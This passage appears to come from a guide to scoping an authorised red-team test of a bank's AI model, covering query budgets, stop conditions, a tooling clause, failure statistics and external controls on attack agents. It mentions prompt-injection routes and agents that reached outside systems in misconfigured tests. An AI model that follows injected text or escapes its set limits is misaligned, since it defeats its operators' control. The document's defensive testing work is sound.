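Thirty scenarios at 800 queries each come to 24,000 queries, which take 40 hours at ten a minute and under seven hours at 60 a minute. The software may also call the attacker model and the judge for every query, which could add 24,000 calls to each. The run can go no faster than the slowest of the target model, the attacker model and the judge.

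The lower rate puts less load on the hosting company, but the run would have to continue overnight or be spread over a week. GitLab avoids attacks at weekends and on holidays so that its red team doesn't call out staff who are off duty. At the higher rate, the bank could finish in one working day while the responsible people are at work, provided the hosting company accepts the traffic.

The team also has to decide how to divide the 800 queries. Four fresh runs of 200 would probably be more useful than one run of 800, because Nasr and colleagues' search usually stalled early.

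The attacker model and the judge both receive the assistant's replies. The staging copy contains no real customer data, but a reply could still reveal the assistant's hidden instructions, and the log will contain working attacks. CSET advises teams to consider whether a tool passes sensitive data through an outside service. The bank requires both models to run on its own machines. This may mean using a weaker attacker model, so the report should mention the restriction.

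GitLab's red team logs its techniques, with times and internet addresses. It includes these logs in its final report after removing the names of accounts and laptops it may have compromised. The bank needs similar records, plus the assistant's replies and any action the assistant took. These records also help the bank's security staff distinguish the test from a real attack on the same day.

### Stopping the test and changing tools

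The agreement has to specify when to stop the test. The bank chooses three conditions: real customer data appears, the test reaches a system that isn't on the agreed list, or the staging copy starts to slow down other services. The same article from the AI Research Center recommends naming the person who can stop the test and deciding in advance whether testers may explore a severe finding further after confirming it.

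If GitLab's red team suspects it has affected live systems, it pauses the activity, immediately informs people named beforehand, and later investigates the cause. The bank lets any tester stop the run but requires its security lead to approve a restart.

Testers may want to change tools midway, for instance because the assistant turns out to be vulnerable to a kind of attack that PyRIT doesn't include. Asking everyone to sign the agreement again would waste days, so the bank lets testers change prompts and settings freely. Its security lead can approve another tool or version on the same machines. A new outside service or a higher rate also needs permission from the company it affects. The log should record when each change took effect so that the team can report earlier and later results separately.

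Some testers object that detailed rules make them predictable. The AI Research Center's article accepts that this happens when rules prescribe every prompt, and recommends fixing the target, authority and safety limits but leaving testers free to explore within them. A strict list of tools can still get in a tester's way, so approval needs to be quick.

### A short tooling clause

The bank and the team could write their agreement on tools like this:

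> Testers may attack the staging assistant by hand or with PyRIT 1.1.0, using the attacker model and judge named in Schedule A. They may write their own prompts and attack code and change the tool's settings. Software may send no more than 60 queries a minute and 24,000 in total, including failed and repeated queries. The tool, both models and all logs must stay on the bank's machines. Testers must log every query, reply and action with its time, and the bank will delete the logs 90 days after the final report. Testers must stop immediately if they see real customer data, reach a system not listed in Schedule B, slow down another service or receive a stop order from the bank. Only the bank's security lead may approve a restart. The security lead must approve any other tool, version or model in writing, and a change that affects another company also needs that company's written permission.

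A lawyer would still need to add definitions and terms on liability.

### If the client permits manual work only

Suppose the bank wants people to write and send every prompt themselves. Two testers who each attack the assistant for six hours a day over ten days have 120 hours between them. At 20 messages an hour, about the rate at which Zhang and colleagues' experts submitted attacks, they can send 2,400 messages, or 80 for each scenario. This is a tenth of the automated budget of 24,000, which would take them 1,200 hours to send.

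With so few attempts, the team should change what it tests. It could keep the 12 scenarios that would do the most damage and use 200 messages on each. It could replace one of the testers with a fraud investigator who knows how criminals talk bank staff into breaking rules. It would drop the long series of small wording changes and most of the encoded prompts.

The team should also ask why the client wants to ban tools. If the bank is worried about overloading the staging copy, a rate limit would solve the problem. If it is worried about replies leaving its network, it can insist on local models. Even a client with a good reason for a ban might allow a script to replay attacks that people have already found. This would show how reliably the attacks work without searching for new ones.

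### What a limit does to the conclusion

Suppose the manual testers make 80 attempts at a scenario and all of them fail. An attack that works once in every 100 attempts on average has a 45 percent chance of failing 80 times in a row (0.99⁸⁰), but only a 0.03 percent chance of failing 800 times. When n independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate that is still plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is:

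1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This gives 3.7 percent after 80 attempts and 0.4 percent after 800. These figures are only a rough guide because real attempts aren't independent, and they apply only to attacks like the ones the testers tried. The bank can report that two people failed to break the scenario in 80 messages, but it has learned little about what an attacker could do with a script.

Lifting a limit can cause the opposite error. Suppose the live assistant accepts 100 messages a day from each customer, and PyRIT, with that limit turned off, breaks a scenario on its 600th query. An outsider with one account would need six days to send that many messages, and the bank might notice and lock the account. The test therefore overstates how easily an outsider could find this attack by trial and error.

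Testing without the live limits doesn't necessarily overstate how easily an outsider could use the attack. Someone could develop it with several accounts or copy it from another attacker, and would then need only one message to use it. OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to assume that attackers already know the attacks in the test. The bank should fix the flaw and report how many queries the tool needed to find it. The team should also replay the attack with the live limits switched on. OWASP's earlier guide recommends testing the rate limits themselves and checking whether monitoring notices a large number of attacks that are each too small to set off an alarm.

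Other limits similarly restrict what testers can conclude. A dummy transfer service can't reveal flaws in the real one, and a test through the chat window can't show what happens when the assistant reads a malicious payment reference. OWASP AI Exchange recommends reporting untested threat categories as findings. The head of digital services can then delay untested features, such as transfers, and release the rest.

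### Limits on attack agents

An attack agent needs stricter controls than a fuzzer because it chooses its own actions. Even approving a particular version may not determine what it will do. Gautam and colleagues' agent rewrites its own attack program, so the code could change within hours of a client approving it.

Written instructions aren't enough to keep an agent within its limits. It may misunderstand them, or the target's replies may contain text that leads it to ignore them. OWASP AI Exchange warns that controls written only in a system prompt are not enforced against prompt injection. The warning is about agents under test, but an attack agent also reads text that its operators don't control. The bank therefore needs to enforce the limits outside the agent:

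| Written limit | Control that enforces it |
|---|---|
| Attack only the staging assistant | The network blocks every connection except those to the assistant, the local models and the log server |
| Use only test accounts | The agent's machine holds no other passwords or keys, and the test accounts expire when the test ends |
| Send at most 60 queries a minute and 24,000 in total | A separate program counts the queries and cuts off the connection at either limit |
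| Log everything | A separate server keeps records that the agent can't alter or delete |
| Stop when told | A person can disconnect the agent's machine without the agent's cooperation |

In 2026, AI agents reached outside systems during tests that people had misconfigured. Before starting the agent, someone should try, from its machine, to open an outside website, log in to the live bank and exceed the rate limit, and confirm that all three attempts fail.

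A person watching the logs may react too slowly. At 60 queries a minute, an agent can send 600 in the ten minutes it takes someone to notice a problem and find the right colleague. The bank should therefore have software cut the connection if real customer data appears, although this works only for data the software can recognise.

Cutting an agent off from the internet also makes it less capable, because it can't look up new research or download software during the test. The team can collect the papers and programs it expects the agent to need, have the security lead approve them, and copy them to the agent's machine before the test starts. If the agent needs something else, it has to wait for a person to approve it.
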